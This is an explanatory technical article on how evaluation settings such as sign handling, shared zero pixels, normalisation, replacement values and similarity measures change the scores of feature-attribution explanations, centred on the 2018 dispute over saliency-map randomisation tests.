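# How Evaluation Settings Change the Scores of Feature-Attribution Explanations

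## What the scores measure and which choices they require

A feature-attribution explanation is a list of numbers that rate how much each part of an input mattered to a single prediction of a machine-learning model. When the model classifies images, the parts are usually pixels, and people view the numbers as a heatmap over the image. Such a list is called an attribution map, or often a saliency map. Researchers have proposed dozens of methods for producing these maps. Different methods can give conflicting maps for the same prediction, so researchers have also developed ways to score them. In *Unifying VXAI*, Dembinsky, Lucieri and colleagues (2025) searched the literature on these scores up to January 2025 and found 362 publications that proposed a score or a variant of one, which they sorted into 41 groups.

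Most of the argument about settings concerns two families of score. A randomisation test replaces some of the model's weights (the numbers it learned in training) with random ones and checks that the attribution map changes. A faithfulness score removes the features that the map rates highly and checks that the model's output changes. Both require the evaluator to make several choices, such as what to put in place of a removed pixel. These choices, called evaluation settings, can change how methods rank. In *From Flexibility to Manipulation*, Wickstrøm, Höhne and Hedström (2024) moved one method from last place to first among three by filling removed pixels with a blur instead of noise.

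### Attribution maps and six methods that produce them

ImageNet, a large collection of labelled pictures, includes a photograph of a burning match. ResNet-50, a widely used image classifier, gives the label "match stick" a probability of 0.535 for this photograph. An attribution map for that prediction assigns a positive number to pixels that count as evidence for the label, perhaps those in the flame, and a negative number to pixels that count against it. An explanation method $g$ takes a model $f$ and an input $x = (x_1, \dots, x_d)$ and returns a map $e = g(f, x) = (e_1, \dots, e_d)$. At the common input size of 224 by 224 pixels, $d$ is 50,176.

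The simplest method is the gradient, the derivative $\partial f / \partial x_i$ of the class score with respect to each pixel. It measures how fast the score changes when that pixel changes slightly. Gradient times input multiplies this derivative by the pixel's value, which tends to give less noisy maps. It also gives zero to any pixel whose value is zero, regardless of how the model uses it.

Integrated gradients starts from a reference input $\bar{x}$, often an all-black image, that stands for the absence of the features. It averages the gradient along the straight line from the reference to the real input and multiplies the result by the difference between the two:

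$$e_i = (x_i - \bar{x}_i) \int_0^1 \frac{\partial f(\bar{x} + \alpha (x - \bar{x}))}{\partial x_i} \, d\alpha$$

The numbers then add up to $f(x) - f(\bar{x})$. The reference input is the attribution baseline.

Guided backpropagation also works backwards through the network, but it sets every negative gradient entry to zero at the rectified linear units, the components that pass positive signals and block negative ones. Wang, Zhang and colleagues (2024) point out in *Gradient based Feature Attribution in Explainable AI* that the method therefore cannot identify features that lower the class score.

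Layer-wise relevance propagation (LRP) starts with the class score at the output and uses fixed rules to redistribute it backwards, layer by layer, until every pixel has a share. One common variant is equivalent to gradient times input, up to a scaling factor, in networks of rectified linear units without bias terms.

KernelSHAP needs no access to the model's internals. It switches random subsets of features off, records the output each time, and fits a weighted linear model to the results. The coefficients approximate Shapley values from game theory. A feature's Shapley value is its contribution to the output, averaged over all the orders in which the features could be added.

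### Why there is usually no right answer to compare with

Requiring only that a map add up to the prediction it explains gives one equation in 50,176 unknowns, which infinitely many maps satisfy. Wang and colleagues make this point and add that "importance" has no rigorous mathematical definition. Designers of explanation methods use axioms to narrow the options. One axiom requires that a feature the model ignores get zero, and another that two interchangeable features get equal numbers. Wang and colleagues regard such axioms as necessary and desirable, but a method can satisfy them and still produce nothing useful.

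Viewers also cannot tell whether the method is correct just by looking at the map. If a map for the match highlights the background, the method may have failed, or the classifier may rely on the background. A viewer who expects the flame to be highlighted will reject the map in both cases.

There are exceptions, because a researcher can build a synthetic dataset in which a known rule determines the label, or explain a model simple enough to read, such as a small decision tree. Dembinsky and colleagues count 119 publications that compare explanations with annotated or synthetic data, and 12 that use readable models. But 69 of the 119 rely on human annotation, which measures agreement with human expectations rather than with the model's reasoning. The other 50 use synthetic data, which is a better guide to that reasoning, although some of the datasets leave the model more than one valid way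 to reach the label.

No one knows the correct map for an ordinary trained network, so evaluators test for properties that a correct map should have. Randomisation tests check whether the map depends on what the model learned. Faithfulness scores measure whether removing the features it rates highly changes the output. Without the correct map, evaluators also can't find the best settings by checking which ones rank it first. Wickstrøm and colleagues observe that researchers choose values by judgement, often following earlier papers, and that those papers use different values.

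### The randomisation test, step by step

*Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps* (Adebayo, Gilmer and colleagues, 2018) introduced the model parameter randomisation test (MPRT), partly because the output of some explanation methods looked strikingly like that of an edge detector, which outlines the objects in a picture without using a model or training data. A convincing picture was therefore poor evidence that a map depended on the model. For a simple model such as $f(x) = w_1 x_1 + w_2 x_2$, the gradient map is $(w_1, w_2)$, so changing the weights changes the map. The MPRT checks whether maps also change when the weights are randomised in networks with millions of them.

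1. Explain. Compute the map for an input with the trained weights $\theta$.
2. Randomise. Replace some of the weights with fresh random ones. *Setting: layer order.* Adebayo and colleagues ran a cascade from the output layer down, in which each step destroys one more layer until nothing learned remains. They also randomised one layer at a time and kept the others intact.
3. Explain again. Apply the same method to the same input and the altered model.
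4. Compare. Put both maps on a common scale and compute how alike they are. *Settings: treatment of signs, normalisation, similarity measure.*

With $N$ test inputs, the score after randomisation step $\ell$ is

$$s_\ell = \frac{1}{N} \sum_{n=1}^{N} \rho\Big(\nu\big(g(f_{\theta}, x^{(n)})\big),\ \nu\big(g(f_{\theta_\ell}, x^{(n)})\big)\Big)$$

where $\theta_\ell$ stands for the partly random weights, $\nu$ for the rescaling (with or without absolute values) and $\rho$ for the similarity measure. A low value is good. A value near 1 means that the map barely depends on the weights just destroyed, and such a map is no help to someone who wants to debug the model.

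The usual choices for $\rho$ measure different kinds of similarity. Spearman rank correlation sorts the pixels of each map from lowest to highest and correlates the two sets of ranks. A score of 1 means the same order, 0 means no relation, and −1 means the reverse order. The score doesn't depend on which pixels are neighbours, so shuffling the pixels of both maps in the same way would leave it unchanged. The structural similarity index (SSIM) takes neighbourhoods into account by moving a small window over both maps, comparing the means, variances and covariance of the matching patches, and averaging the results. Identical maps score 1. Adebayo and colleagues used both measures, along with a correlation between histograms of gradients, which summarise the directions of local edges.

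They computed Spearman correlation twice, once on the signed maps and once on their absolute values, and scaled the maps to the range from −1 to 1. They acknowledged that scaling discards some information, such as the meaningful total that integrated gradients add up to, but argued that it would not affect how people perceive the maps. This is a reasonable defence of scaling when people look at the maps, but a weaker one when a score is computed from them.

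Seven years later, Dembinsky and colleagues describe much the same options. An evaluator can randomise the whole network, single layers, or layers in succession from the top or the bottom, then compare the explanations using SSIM, correlation or any other suitable measure. Their review does not settle on a standard version.

### A faithfulness score, step by step

Faithfulness scores come in many more versions than the randomisation test. The same review counts 75 publications that propose or vary scores based on removing features in an order guided by the explanation, against 5 for the randomisation test. These counts don't measure how often people use the scores. Wickstrøm and colleagues give a general recipe that covers most faithfulness scores.

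1. Rank the features by their numbers in the map. *Settings: removal order, treatment of signs, normalisation.* Most relevant first (MoRF) removes the highest-rated features at the start, and least relevant first (LeRF) removes them at the end.
2. Group them into $K$ sets $S_1, \dots, S_K$ of equal size. *Setting: group size.*
3. Remove the groups one after another, so that after step $k$ every feature in $S_1 \cup \dots \cup S_k$ is gone. A network needs an input of fixed size, so "gone" means overwritten. *Setting: replacement value.*
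4. Record the model's output $\hat{y}_k$ after each step, with $\hat{y}_0$ for the intact input. *Setting: stopping point.* The standard practice is to continue until the whole image is gone, but some evaluators stop once the predicted label changes.
5. Summarise the outputs in one number. *Setting: area or correlation.*

The outputs plotted against the share of features removed form the faithfulness curve. One common summary is the area under it (AUC), here computed with the trapezium rule and scaled so that the full width is 1:

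$$\mathrm{AUC} = \frac{1}{K} \sum_{k=1}^{K} \frac{\hat{y}_{k-1} + \hat{y}_k}{2}$$

Under MoRF a small area is good, because removing the important features should make the output collapse early. Under LeRF a large area is good. The other common summary is the correlation between the outputs and the total attribution in each group:

$$r = \mathrm{corr}\big((\tilde{e}_1, \dots, \tilde{e}_K),\ (\hat{y}_1, \dots, \hat{y}_K)\big), \qquad \tilde{e}_k = \sum_{i \in S_k} e_i$$

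An invented example makes the arithmetic concrete. Cut a picture of a match into four features: flame, head, stick and background. Map P rates them 0.42, 0.22, 0.12 and 0.04 in that order. Map Q gives the same four numbers to stick, flame, background and head. With MoRF and one feature per group, suppose the model returns these outputs (all invented):

| Features removed | Output, order of map P | Output, order of map Q |
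|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.90 | 0.90 |
| 1 | 0.50 | 0.84 |
| 2 | 0.30 | 0.42 |
| 3 | 0.15 | 0.38 |
| 4 | 0.10 | 0.10 |

The area is 0.36 for P and 0.54 for Q, so P scores clearly better. Removing the features in pairs leaves the model, the maps and the recorded outputs unchanged, but only the rows for 0, 2 and 4 features count. The areas then become 0.40 for P and 0.46 for Q, and the gap shrinks from 0.18 to 0.06.

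By the formula above, the correlation is 0.99 for P and 0.98 for Q. The two are nearly equal because the group totals fall by construction and the outputs fall as the picture disappears. Correlating the totals with the *drop* in output at each step instead gives 0.99 for P but −0.29 for Q. If a paper reports only "the correlation", readers can't tell which of these it computed.

On real images, the group size also affects how much computation the test takes. Removing one pixel at a time from a 224-by-224 image takes 50,176 runs of the model, while removing 224 pixels at a time takes 224 runs. With very small groups, the network can also respond erratically because only a few pixels change at each step, and very large groups make the curve too coarse for comparing methods.

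No default replacement value is neutral. Black may work for natural photographs, but in MNIST, a dataset of white handwritten digits on black, replacing a background pixel with black changes nothing. Noise and blur avoid that problem but create inputs unlike anything in the training data. Wang and colleagues note that when the output then drops, it is hard to tell whether the cause is the loss of an important feature or the damage from the replacement.

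Normalisation matters less here than its inclusion in every list of settings suggests, at least when the curve is summarised as an area. Dividing a whole map by a positive constant doesn't change the ranking, so the curve stays the same. Taking absolute values can change the ranking, because strong evidence against the label then moves to the front.

Many authors use the names deletion, which removes features from the full image, and insertion, which restores them to an empty or blurred one. If the replacement value is the same, inserting the most relevant features first produces the same images as deleting the least relevant first, in reverse order, so deletion and insertion scores are MoRF and LeRF scores, respectively, under other names. Dembinsky and colleagues connect MoRF deletion with correctness (the top-rated features matter) and LeRF deletion with completeness (the map leaves out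 nothing that matters).

### Settings of the score and settings of the method

Explanation methods have their own settings, which are easy to confuse with evaluation settings because the two share some terms. "Baseline" is the most confusing of these. In integrated gradients, it means the reference input $\bar{x}$ used to calculate the map, but papers on faithfulness often use it for the replacement value, which is used only to score the finished map. Changing the reference input therefore changes the map itself, while changing the replacement value changes only the score. Blur can also belong to either stage, because some methods blur parts of the image to produce their maps, and evaluations can use blur as the replacement.

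Bansal, Agarwal and Nguyen (2020), in *SAM*, studied how the settings of an explanation method change its output. They used 1,735 ImageNet pictures that four classifiers all labelled correctly. The classifiers were the standard GoogLeNet and ResNet-50 and two "robust" versions trained to withstand small adversarial changes to the pixels. They varied one setting of one explanation method at a time. For a picture of a burning match, three values of a setting in each of four methods produced twelve different maps. For LIME, which hides random sets of image segments and fits a simple model to the classifier's outputs, only the random seed changed.

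They scored every map in three ways. Localisation error measures how badly the map misses the main object, and the other two scores are insertion and deletion. For each picture they computed the mean and standard deviation over the values of the setting, then averaged both over all pictures. For ResNet-50 the results were:

| Setting of the method that varied | Localisation error | Insertion | Deletion |
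|---|---|---|---|
| LIME: random seed | 0.295 ± 0.157 | 0.722 ± 0.042 | 0.180 ± 0.028 |
| Sliding patch: width 52 to 54 pixels | 0.465 ± 0.118 | 0.596 ± 0.023 | 0.258 ± 0.017 |
| Sliding patch: width 5 to 53 pixels | 0.416 ± 0.283 | 0.485 ± 0.149 | 0.234 ± 0.089 |
| SmoothGrad: number of noisy copies | 0.263 ± 0.114 | 0.201 ± 0.039 | 0.234 ± 0.045 |
| Meaningful Perturbation: random seed | 0.265 ± 0.189 | 0.618 ± 0.056 | 0.206 ± 0.052 |

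(Sliding patch moves a blank square over the image and records the change in output, SmoothGrad averages gradients over noisy copies of the input, and Meaningful Perturbation searches for the smallest blurred region that destroys the prediction.)

Localisation was by far the most sensitive score. Changing the patch width by one pixel left the maps almost identical, with an SSIM of 0.96, but the localisation error varied by about a quarter of its mean. Insertion and deletion were more stable under a new random seed but not across a wide range of patch sizes, where the deletion score varied by more than a third of its mean. All three scores were on average 2.4 times less variable on the robust classifiers, so part of the instability comes from the classifier rather than the explanation method.

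These spreads are for individual pictures, but most papers report averages over a dataset, where much of the variation cancels out. When Bansal and colleagues measured the spread after averaging, LIME's random seed hardly affected the insertion score, while the number of image segments produced a spread 130.5 times as large. Explanations of single predictions can therefore be unstable even when the average is stable, and someone who wants to know why the model labelled one particular picture as a match can't average over other pictures.

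Bansal and colleagues varied the methods and left the scoring procedure alone. Holding the maps fixed and varying the scoring opens up at least as much room. Wickstrøm and colleagues collected common choices from the literature and ended up with three group sizes, three replacement values, and normalisation on or off. That makes eighteen versions of one score, with removal order and summary still fixed. Dembinsky and colleagues advise evaluators to use several complementary scores, ideally under different but reasonable settings, and to compare the results with random explanations, since few scores come with a threshold for "good". The main settings and their usual values are these:

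| Evaluation setting | Usual values | Score |
|---|---|---|
| Layer order | Top-down cascade, bottom-up cascade, one layer at a time, all layers at once | Randomisation test |
| Similarity measure | Spearman rank correlation, SSIM, correlation of histograms of gradients | Randomisation test |
| Treatment of signs | Keep signs, take absolute values | Both |
| Normalisation | None, division by the largest absolute value, min–max scaling to the range 0 to 1, standardising by mean and standard deviation | Both |
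| Removal order | MoRF, LeRF, random | Faithfulness score |
| Group size | As many pixels as the image is wide (28 on MNIST, 224 on ImageNet), half or double that, image segments | Faithfulness score |
| Replacement value | Black, mean colour, uniform or Gaussian noise, blur, values from other examples | Faithfulness score |
| Stopping point | Whole image removed, predicted label changes | Faithfulness score |
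| Summary | Area under the curve, correlation with attribution totals | Faithfulness score |

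## The 2018 dispute over signs and zero-valued pixels

Most researchers learned of the randomisation test from two papers that a group at Google Brain wrote in 2018. The first concluded that the maps it examined barely depend on a network's weights. Two other Google researchers then argued that this result came from two evaluation settings: the group had dropped the signs of the attributions and had included pixels whose attribution would be zero for any network. The second paper, later that year, found fault with only some of the methods.

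### The workshop paper

Adebayo, Gilmer and colleagues (2018) published the first paper, *Local Explanation Methods for Deep Neural Networks Lack Sensitivity to Parameter Values*, as a short workshop contribution. They tested three networks: Inception v3, a large image classifier trained on ImageNet, and a small convolutional network and a small plain feed-forward network, both trained on MNIST. For each dataset they took 200 images, randomised the weights from the output layer down, and computed the Spearman correlation between the maps before and after randomisation.

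The methods included the gradient, integrated gradients, SmoothGrad, guided backpropagation and Guided Grad-CAM. Grad-CAM makes a coarse heatmap from the last convolutional layer and sets negative values to zero. Guided Grad-CAM multiplies that heatmap by the guided backpropagation map. On Inception v3, guided backpropagation and Guided Grad-CAM showed no change no matter how much of the network was randomized. The correlations for the gradient and integrated gradients fell at first and then held steady while the middle of the network was randomized.

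The paper concluded from this that random networks produce maps "both visually and quantitatively similar" to those of trained ones. It conjectured that the maps mostly reflect the lower layers, where a network's architecture strongly influences the features even before training. Random networks still respond to structure in an image, and the paper cites an earlier finding that features from a randomly initialised convolutional network were good enough to classify MNIST digits with 2% error.

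Its description of the similarity measure says nothing about signs. That the group took absolute values before ranking the pixels comes from the reply.

### The reply: what the correlation was measuring

In *A Note About*, Sundararajan and Taly (2018) limited their response to integrated gradients on MNIST. They had a stake as two of the method's three inventors. Their argument starts from the factor $x_i - \bar{x}_i$ in the method's formula, the difference between the pixel and the attribution baseline. With a black baseline, a black pixel's attribution is exactly zero for every network, trained or random. Nearly 80% of the pixels in a typical MNIST image are black.

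Taking absolute values makes every nonzero pixel positive, and zeros shared by two maps then raise their Spearman correlation. Two 100-pixel maps illustrate the size of the effect. The same 80 pixels are zero in both, and the other 20 have unrelated values with random signs.

With absolute values, the steps are:

1. Rank the pixels from lowest to highest. The 80 zeros tie for ranks 1 to 80, so each gets the average, 40.5. The other 20 take ranks 81 to 100, with an average of 90.5.
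2. Compare these with the overall mean rank, 50.5. The zeros lie 10 below it and the others lie 40 above it on average, in both maps.
3. Compute the covariance of the two sets of ranks. The zeros contribute $0.8 \times 10^2 = 80$ and the others $0.2 \times 40^2 = 320$, which makes 400. The order within the 20 is unrelated between the maps, so it adds nothing in expectation.
4. Compute the variance of each set. It is the same 400 plus the spread of ranks 81 to 100 around their own mean, $0.2 \times (20^2 - 1)/12 = 6.65$.
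5. Divide: $\rho = 400 / 406.65 \approx 0.98$.

Suppose instead that the signs are kept and each map has 10 negative and 10 positive values. The negatives take ranks 1 to 10, the positives take 91 to 100, and the zeros share rank 50.5, which is the mean, so the zeros contribute nothing to the covariance. The other 20 pixels lie about 45 ranks from the mean, but a pixel that is high in one map is as likely to be low as high in the other, so the products cancel in expectation and $\rho$ is about 0. The expected value is also 0 for random signs without assuming an even split, because flipping every sign in one map reverses its ranking and therefore the sign of $\rho$, and the flipped map is just as likely as the original. For a single pair of maps, $\rho$ typically differs from 0 by about 0.2, which is one reason to average over many images.

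The 0.98 therefore measures which pixels were black. For a large map in which a share $z$ of the pixels is zero in both versions and the rest are positive and unrelated, the same steps give

$$\rho \approx \frac{3z}{3z + (1 - z)^2}$$

At $z = 0.5$ the correlation is 0.86, which agrees with a simulation in which Sundararajan and Taly found a correlation above 0.8 once half the entries were shared zeros. With only 20% shared zeros, the correlation would still be 0.48.

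They then repeated the experiment on 50 MNIST images with three versions of the score:

| Version of Spearman correlation | Integrated gradients after randomisation |
|---|---|
| Absolute values, all pixels | Nearly 1.0 |
| Absolute values, only pixels that are not black | About 0.4 |
| Signed values, all pixels | Falls to 0.0 |

The correlation of 0.4 in the middle row is about the lowest value the method can be expected to reach on these images with this version of the score, so it does not show that the method is partly insensitive to the weights. Once the output layer is random, the gradient is effectively random too, and the map becomes the input multiplied by random numbers. Two such maps still share the input as a factor, so bright pixels tend to get large magnitudes in both. Sundararajan and Taly computed the correlation between pairs of maps built this way and got 0.424, with a 99%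 confidence interval from 0.413 to 0.437.

In the table, restoring the signs lowers the correlation more than removing the black pixels does, although the reply presents the two corrections as a pair. Removing the black pixels lowers the correlation to 0.4, while restoring the signs lowers it to zero with the black pixels still included.

Taking absolute values also obscured differences in the heatmaps, because it gave evidence for a label and evidence against it the same colour. When Sundararajan and Taly drew the two in separate channels, parts of a handwritten "8" visibly changed from positive to negative as the randomisation progressed. The trained network's map followed whole strokes, while the randomised networks' maps were disjointed. The sum of the values in each map also approached zero as the weights were randomised, but stretching each map to the full brightness range hid this.

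They claimed only that the workshop paper had not shown explanation methods to be untrustworthy, and said that they had not shown the methods to be trustworthy either. They agreed that visualisation needed more work, because people look at the pictures rather than the numbers.

### What the second paper did about signs

*Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps* replaced the workshop paper and, according to a note added to the earlier text, addresses the concerns in the reply. It added gradient times input and plain Grad-CAM to the methods, and Fashion MNIST (small pictures of clothing in the MNIST format) to the datasets. On MNIST, the small convolutional network reached 99.2% accuracy and the small feed-forward network 98.7%. Adebayo and colleagues randomised Inception v3 in 17 stages and plotted the Spearman correlation both with and without absolute values. They also compared a gradient map with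 pure noise, and all four of their similarity measures came out within 0.002 of zero. A high value therefore couldn't come from the formula alone, but it could still come from something the two maps share for reasons unrelated to the weights, such as the input.

Their conclusions were narrower than before. The gradient and Grad-CAM passed, but guided backpropagation and Guided Grad-CAM failed on every architecture and dataset. In a further test with a network that estimates a child's age from bone X-rays, the guided backpropagation map was virtually the same whether the weights were trained or completely random.

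Integrated gradients and gradient times input had mixed results. With signs kept, the correlation between their maps for the original and randomised models fell to zero almost as soon as the top layers were random. On Inception v3, their curves coincided with that of the gradient, which had passed the test. With absolute values, the correlation stayed high, and a viewer could still make out the bird in the test photograph after several stages of randomisation. Adebayo and colleagues called this a dichotomy between visual perception and ranking.

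Adebayo and colleagues accepted the point about signs. But while Sundararajan and Taly objected to displays that hide the sign, Adebayo and colleagues thought the danger lay in relying on visual inspection at all, since an analyst could easily mistake a map from a network trained on random labels for a legitimate one. All four of their measures include the zero-valued pixels. They treated the zeros as part of a more general effect, in which the input dominates the product of input and gradient, most visibly when the background is zero.

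Some evidence suggests that this effect is more than an artefact of the two disputed settings. The second paper also computed SSIM on ImageNet maps with their signs kept, and the scores still reflected how similar the integrated-gradients maps looked before and after randomisation. Shared zeros are unlikely to be the cause, because few pixels in a photograph match the baseline exactly. The remaining explanation is that the input is a factor in both maps. However, SSIM doesn't fully match the verdicts, since Grad-CAM passed but appeared at the top of the plot beside the two methods that failed.

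*Is Task-Agnostic Explainable AI a Myth?* (2023) later summarized the tests, reporting that only two of the methods fully passed and that some measures gave different results from visual inspection. Whether integrated gradients passes depends on the measure. Adebayo and colleagues described their work as a step towards better evaluation "rather than a verdict on existing methods".

### When the sign means something

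In an integrated-gradients map, the sign separates evidence for a label from evidence against it. Someone who wants to know why a classifier rejected a label needs that distinction, and a score that ignores the sign rates a complete reversal of the explanation as perfect agreement. *LAYER* (2025), a study of low back pain, keeps positive and negative attributions to each tissue layer separate. It tests whether larger positive values go with higher odds of pain and larger negative values with lower odds, which would be impossible with absolute values.

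The sign of a plain gradient is less informative. It indicates whether making a pixel *brighter* would raise the score, which depends on whether the object is light on dark or dark on light. A user who only wants to find the regions the model is sensitive to can drop the sign without losing much. For a similar reason, Khakzar, Baselizadeh and colleagues (2019), in *Improving Feature Attribution through Input-specific Network Pruning*, sum absolute values over channels when they map the importance of units inside a network, so that units contributing in either direction show up.

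Signed correlation can also make a method look more sensitive than it is. Suppose randomising the output layer leaves the map unchanged for half of the test images and reverses every sign in the map for the other half. The correlations are 1 and −1, and their average is 0. The method passes, yet the absolute values in every map are unchanged, so a user who views unsigned heatmaps would see no difference. This case is extreme, but it shows why a mean signed correlation near zero is weak evidence on its own. Binder et al. (2022) point out that a map of pure noise also does well in a top-down test.

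The score should treat signs as the map's user will. If the user will see an unsigned heatmap, absolute values are the right choice, but the evaluator must then either leave out pixels with shared zeros or report what a random map of the same form would score, as Sundararajan and Taly did with 0.424. If the user will read the map as evidence for and against, the signed score is the relevant one. When both uses are likely, reporting both scores takes little extra work. Khakzar and colleagues did so in 2019 for a ResNet-50 and 1,000 ImageNet images. As in 2018, guided backpropagation failed and the plain gradient was among the most sensitive methods.

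### Does the verdict depend on the task?

Two 2021 papers raised a different objection. In *Revisiting Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps*, Yona and Greenfeld (2021) argued that the choice of images confounds the test. An MNIST image contains only a digit, so a random network that merely responds to whatever is in the image will produce a map of the digit, as will a trained network that uses the digit correctly. The match between the two maps is therefore not evidence against the explanation method. Yona and Greenfeld suspected that ImageNet has a milder form of this problem, since its photographs often show one centred object.

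Their remedy was to include the task explicitly. They compare maps from trained and random networks over several tasks that could have produced the same image:

$$\Lambda(x) = \sum_t \big(S(x; M_t) - S(x; M')\big)\,\Pr(T = t \mid X = x)$$

Here $S$ is the attribution map, $M_t$ is a network trained on task $t$, and $M'$ is a random one. The original test amounts to using only the natural task. Yona and Greenfeld added artificial tasks in which they knew what a correct map should highlight:

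- They deleted the bottom half of some MNIST digits and trained a network to tell damaged digits from whole ones.
- They added a rectangle, an empty circle or nothing to each digit, then trained one network to name the addition and another to name the digit, both to 99% accuracy.
- They pasted together pairs of small ImageNet pictures, such as an espresso and a baboon, where only one of the two determined the label. The trained network reached about 77% accuracy.

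Guided backpropagation, which had failed most clearly in 2018, now passed the test. For the espresso and the baboon, the random network's map covered both pictures, while the trained network's map covered only the espresso. The plain gradient produced the same pattern, so the test was no longer a reason to prefer either method.

This is good evidence that guided backpropagation *can* respond to what a network has learned, and against the view that the method is just an edge detector. It is weaker evidence that the method is fit for use. Yona and Greenfeld judged by example maps and gave no similarity scores. Their criterion is also easy to satisfy, because a change on one task makes the sum nonzero unless changes on other tasks cancel it. They acknowledged that a carefully performed test may be too weak to separate the existing methods. They did not dispute the test's basic premise, that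 a map should depend on the model.

In *Investigating sanity checks for saliency maps with image and text classification*, Kokhlikyan, Miglani and colleagues (2021) computed integrated gradients with and without the factor $x_i - \bar{x}_i$ for Inception on images and for BERT, a language model they had trained to classify the sentiment of film reviews. On images, SSIM after randomisation was almost twice as high with the factor as without it. On text, the attributions changed immediately under randomisation, with or without the factor. BERT represents each word as a long list of numbers, and the researchers summed the attributions over that list to get one value per word, so the positive and negative parts of the input factor tend to cancel.

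They concluded that maps are more sensitive to the weights for text than for images. But the main comparison uses SSIM for images and cosine similarity for text, so both the data and the measure differ. In their appendix, Spearman correlation was close to zero after randomisation for both kinds of data, with and without the input factor. The evidence for an effect of the input factor is stronger than that for a general difference between text and images, and it supports their advice to compare maps with and without the factor.

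The second 2018 paper had already answered part of the task objection. It acknowledged that a map which ignores the weights may still reflect the architecture, and that even a random network's architecture encodes something useful about images, but it limited such maps to tasks where knowing the architecture is enough. That answers someone who wants to debug a particular set of weights, but it doesn't help an evaluator decide whether a method is at fault for producing two similar maps of a lone digit. Later work has mostly kept the original test. *Sanity Checks for Saliency Methods Explaining Object Detectors* (2023) describes Yona and Greenfeld's result and extends the 2018 randomisations to networks that locate objects. *Local Additive Feature Attribution* (2026), a reporting checklist, calls the checks necessary but not sufficient and still lists guided backpropagation as having failed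 them.

### What authors report in 2025 and 2026

Recent papers have not settled on one treatment of signs. *Hidden Monotonicity* (2026) specifies that its Spearman correlation is signed. Even with the signs kept, one of its methods, SplitLRP, failed the randomisation test, with a correlation of about 1.00 after the last three feed-forward layers of the network had been randomised. *Playing the Network Backward* (2026) treats a map as a summary of many weighted paths from the output back to the input. It also compares the trained and randomised networks without relying on the maps, by measuring the distance between their path distributions. That distance separated the two networks even where their maps looked alike.

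Other papers don't make clear how they handled signs. Jeanneret, Simon and Jurie (2025), in *Disentangling Visual Transformers*, report an "absolute rank correlation", which could mean the correlation of absolute maps or the absolute value of the correlation. Under the second reading, a reversed map, with a correlation of −1, would count as a perfect match. *FedXCrop* (2026), on detecting crop disease, reports a mean Spearman correlation without mentioning signs. SmoothGrad scored 0.75 after randomisation of the classifier layer and 0.81 after the next block, and the paper concludes that the method partly fails. That may be right, but the result is difficult to interpret without knowing whether the maps were signed or absolute, because Adebayo and colleagues showed that the absolute correlation can be high when the signed one is near zero. *Beyond Output Faithfulness* (2025) supports its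 argument with the maps for a picture of a sea lion, which gradually lose their structure as the randomisation proceeds.

Shared zeros also cause problems outside image classification. *GNN-VIEW* (2026) explains models of the Earth system in which each prediction depends on a small region, so most attributions are almost zero. It uses Pearson correlation, which compares the values themselves, because the near-zero entries would raise Spearman correlation "in a meaningless way". Pearson correlation is less affected, but it can still be inflated when the signs are removed. In the 100-pixel example, with the 20 magnitudes spread evenly between 0 and 1, it would be about 0.71 on absolute values and about 0 on signed ones.

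## Similarity measures and normalisation in randomisation tests

The plain gradient passed the 2018 randomisation tests and guided backpropagation failed them. Five years later, in *Shortcomings of Top-Down Randomization-Based Sanity Checks*, Binder, Weber and colleagues compared these methods by hiding parts of the image instead of randomising weights, and guided backpropagation scored much higher than the plain gradient. They traced part of the disagreement to the similarity measure, because SSIM and Spearman correlation both give excellent scores to maps that are mostly noise. The choice of normalisation can also move the SSIM score of two unrelated maps from nearly 0 to nearly 1.

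### Two tests with opposite results

Binder and colleagues used three ImageNet classifiers (ResNet-50, DenseNet-121 and EfficientNet-B0) and averaged every result over the first 1,000 images of the ImageNet validation set. They compared the gradient, gradient times input, integrated gradients, guided backpropagation and several variants of LRP.

For the randomisation test they reset the output layer first and then worked down through the network, which took 16 further steps on ResNet-50. They normalised each map and computed the SSIM between the maps from before and after. Their other test was an occlusion test, a faithfulness score that hides regions of the image:

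1. Make a blurred copy of the image.
2. Find the 30 square regions with the highest average attribution. The regions were 15 pixels wide in the main experiment and 8 in a second one.
3. Starting with the highest-rated region, replace each one with the same patch of the blurred copy.
4. Record the probability of the class after each replacement. A faster fall is better.

On a 224-by-224 image, 30 regions of the larger size cover at most 13% of the pixels, and 30 of the smaller size cover at most 4%. The blurred patches keep the original's colours but remove its texture, so the altered image is less unusual than it would be with random patches.

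Guided backpropagation and several LRP variants substantially outperformed all three gradient-based methods in the occlusion test but did worse than them in the randomisation test. Binder and colleagues report in their supplement that they repeated the occlusion test on 4,000 more ImageNet images and on 5,000 images each from MSCOCO and PASCAL VOC, two collections of photographs that often show several objects. The gap between the gradient-based methods and the LRP variants also appeared on MSCOCO. However, they had fine-tuned the MSCOCO classifier from an ImageNet one, so this repeat is not fully independent of the ImageNet test.

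We can't tell from the disagreement alone which test is at fault. Binder and colleagues found one fault in the randomisation test that they could prove without the occlusion results.

### Why noise gets a good score

SSIM compares two maps $A$ and $B$ one small window at a time. For a single window,

$$\mathrm{SSIM}(A, B) = \frac{C_1 + 2\mu_A\mu_B}{\mu_A^2 + \mu_B^2 + C_1} \cdot \frac{C_2 + 2\sigma_{AB}}{\sigma_A^2 + \sigma_B^2 + C_2}$$

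where $\mu_A$ and $\mu_B$ are the means of the two patches, $\sigma_A^2$ and $\sigma_B^2$ their variances, and $\sigma_{AB}$ their covariance. $C_1$ and $C_2$ are small positive constants that prevent division by zero. Their size depends on the range of values the maps can take.

Suppose that $B$ is noise unrelated to $A$.

1. The covariance is zero on average, so the second fraction becomes $C_2 / (\sigma_A^2 + \sigma_B^2 + C_2)$.
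2. The first fraction can't exceed 1 in absolute value, because $2|\mu_A\mu_B|$ is never larger than $\mu_A^2 + \mu_B^2$.
3. Therefore

$$|\mathrm{SSIM}| \le \frac{C_2}{\sigma_A^2 + \sigma_B^2 + C_2}$$

When the variances are much larger than $C_2$, this ceiling is close to zero, which is an excellent score in a randomisation test. Binder and colleagues prove that, for fixed means and variances, zero covariance gives the lowest absolute SSIM of any non-negative covariance. Maps with a slightly negative covariance can score lower, but only by a little, because the ceiling is already near zero.

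Spearman correlation has the same weakness. It is the covariance of the two sets of ranks divided by the product of their standard deviations, so it is zero if the covariance is zero.

Mean squared error, the average squared difference between the maps, might look like a way out. Here a *high* value is good, since it means that the map changed. Binder and colleagues first divide each map by its root mean square, $a = \sqrt{E[A^2]}$ for one map and $b = \sqrt{E[B^2]}$ for the other, so that methods with large numbers gain no advantage. Expanding the square gives

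$$E\left[\left(\frac{A}{a} - \frac{B}{b}\right)^2\right] = 2 - \frac{2\sigma_{AB}}{ab} - \frac{2\mu_A\mu_B}{ab}$$

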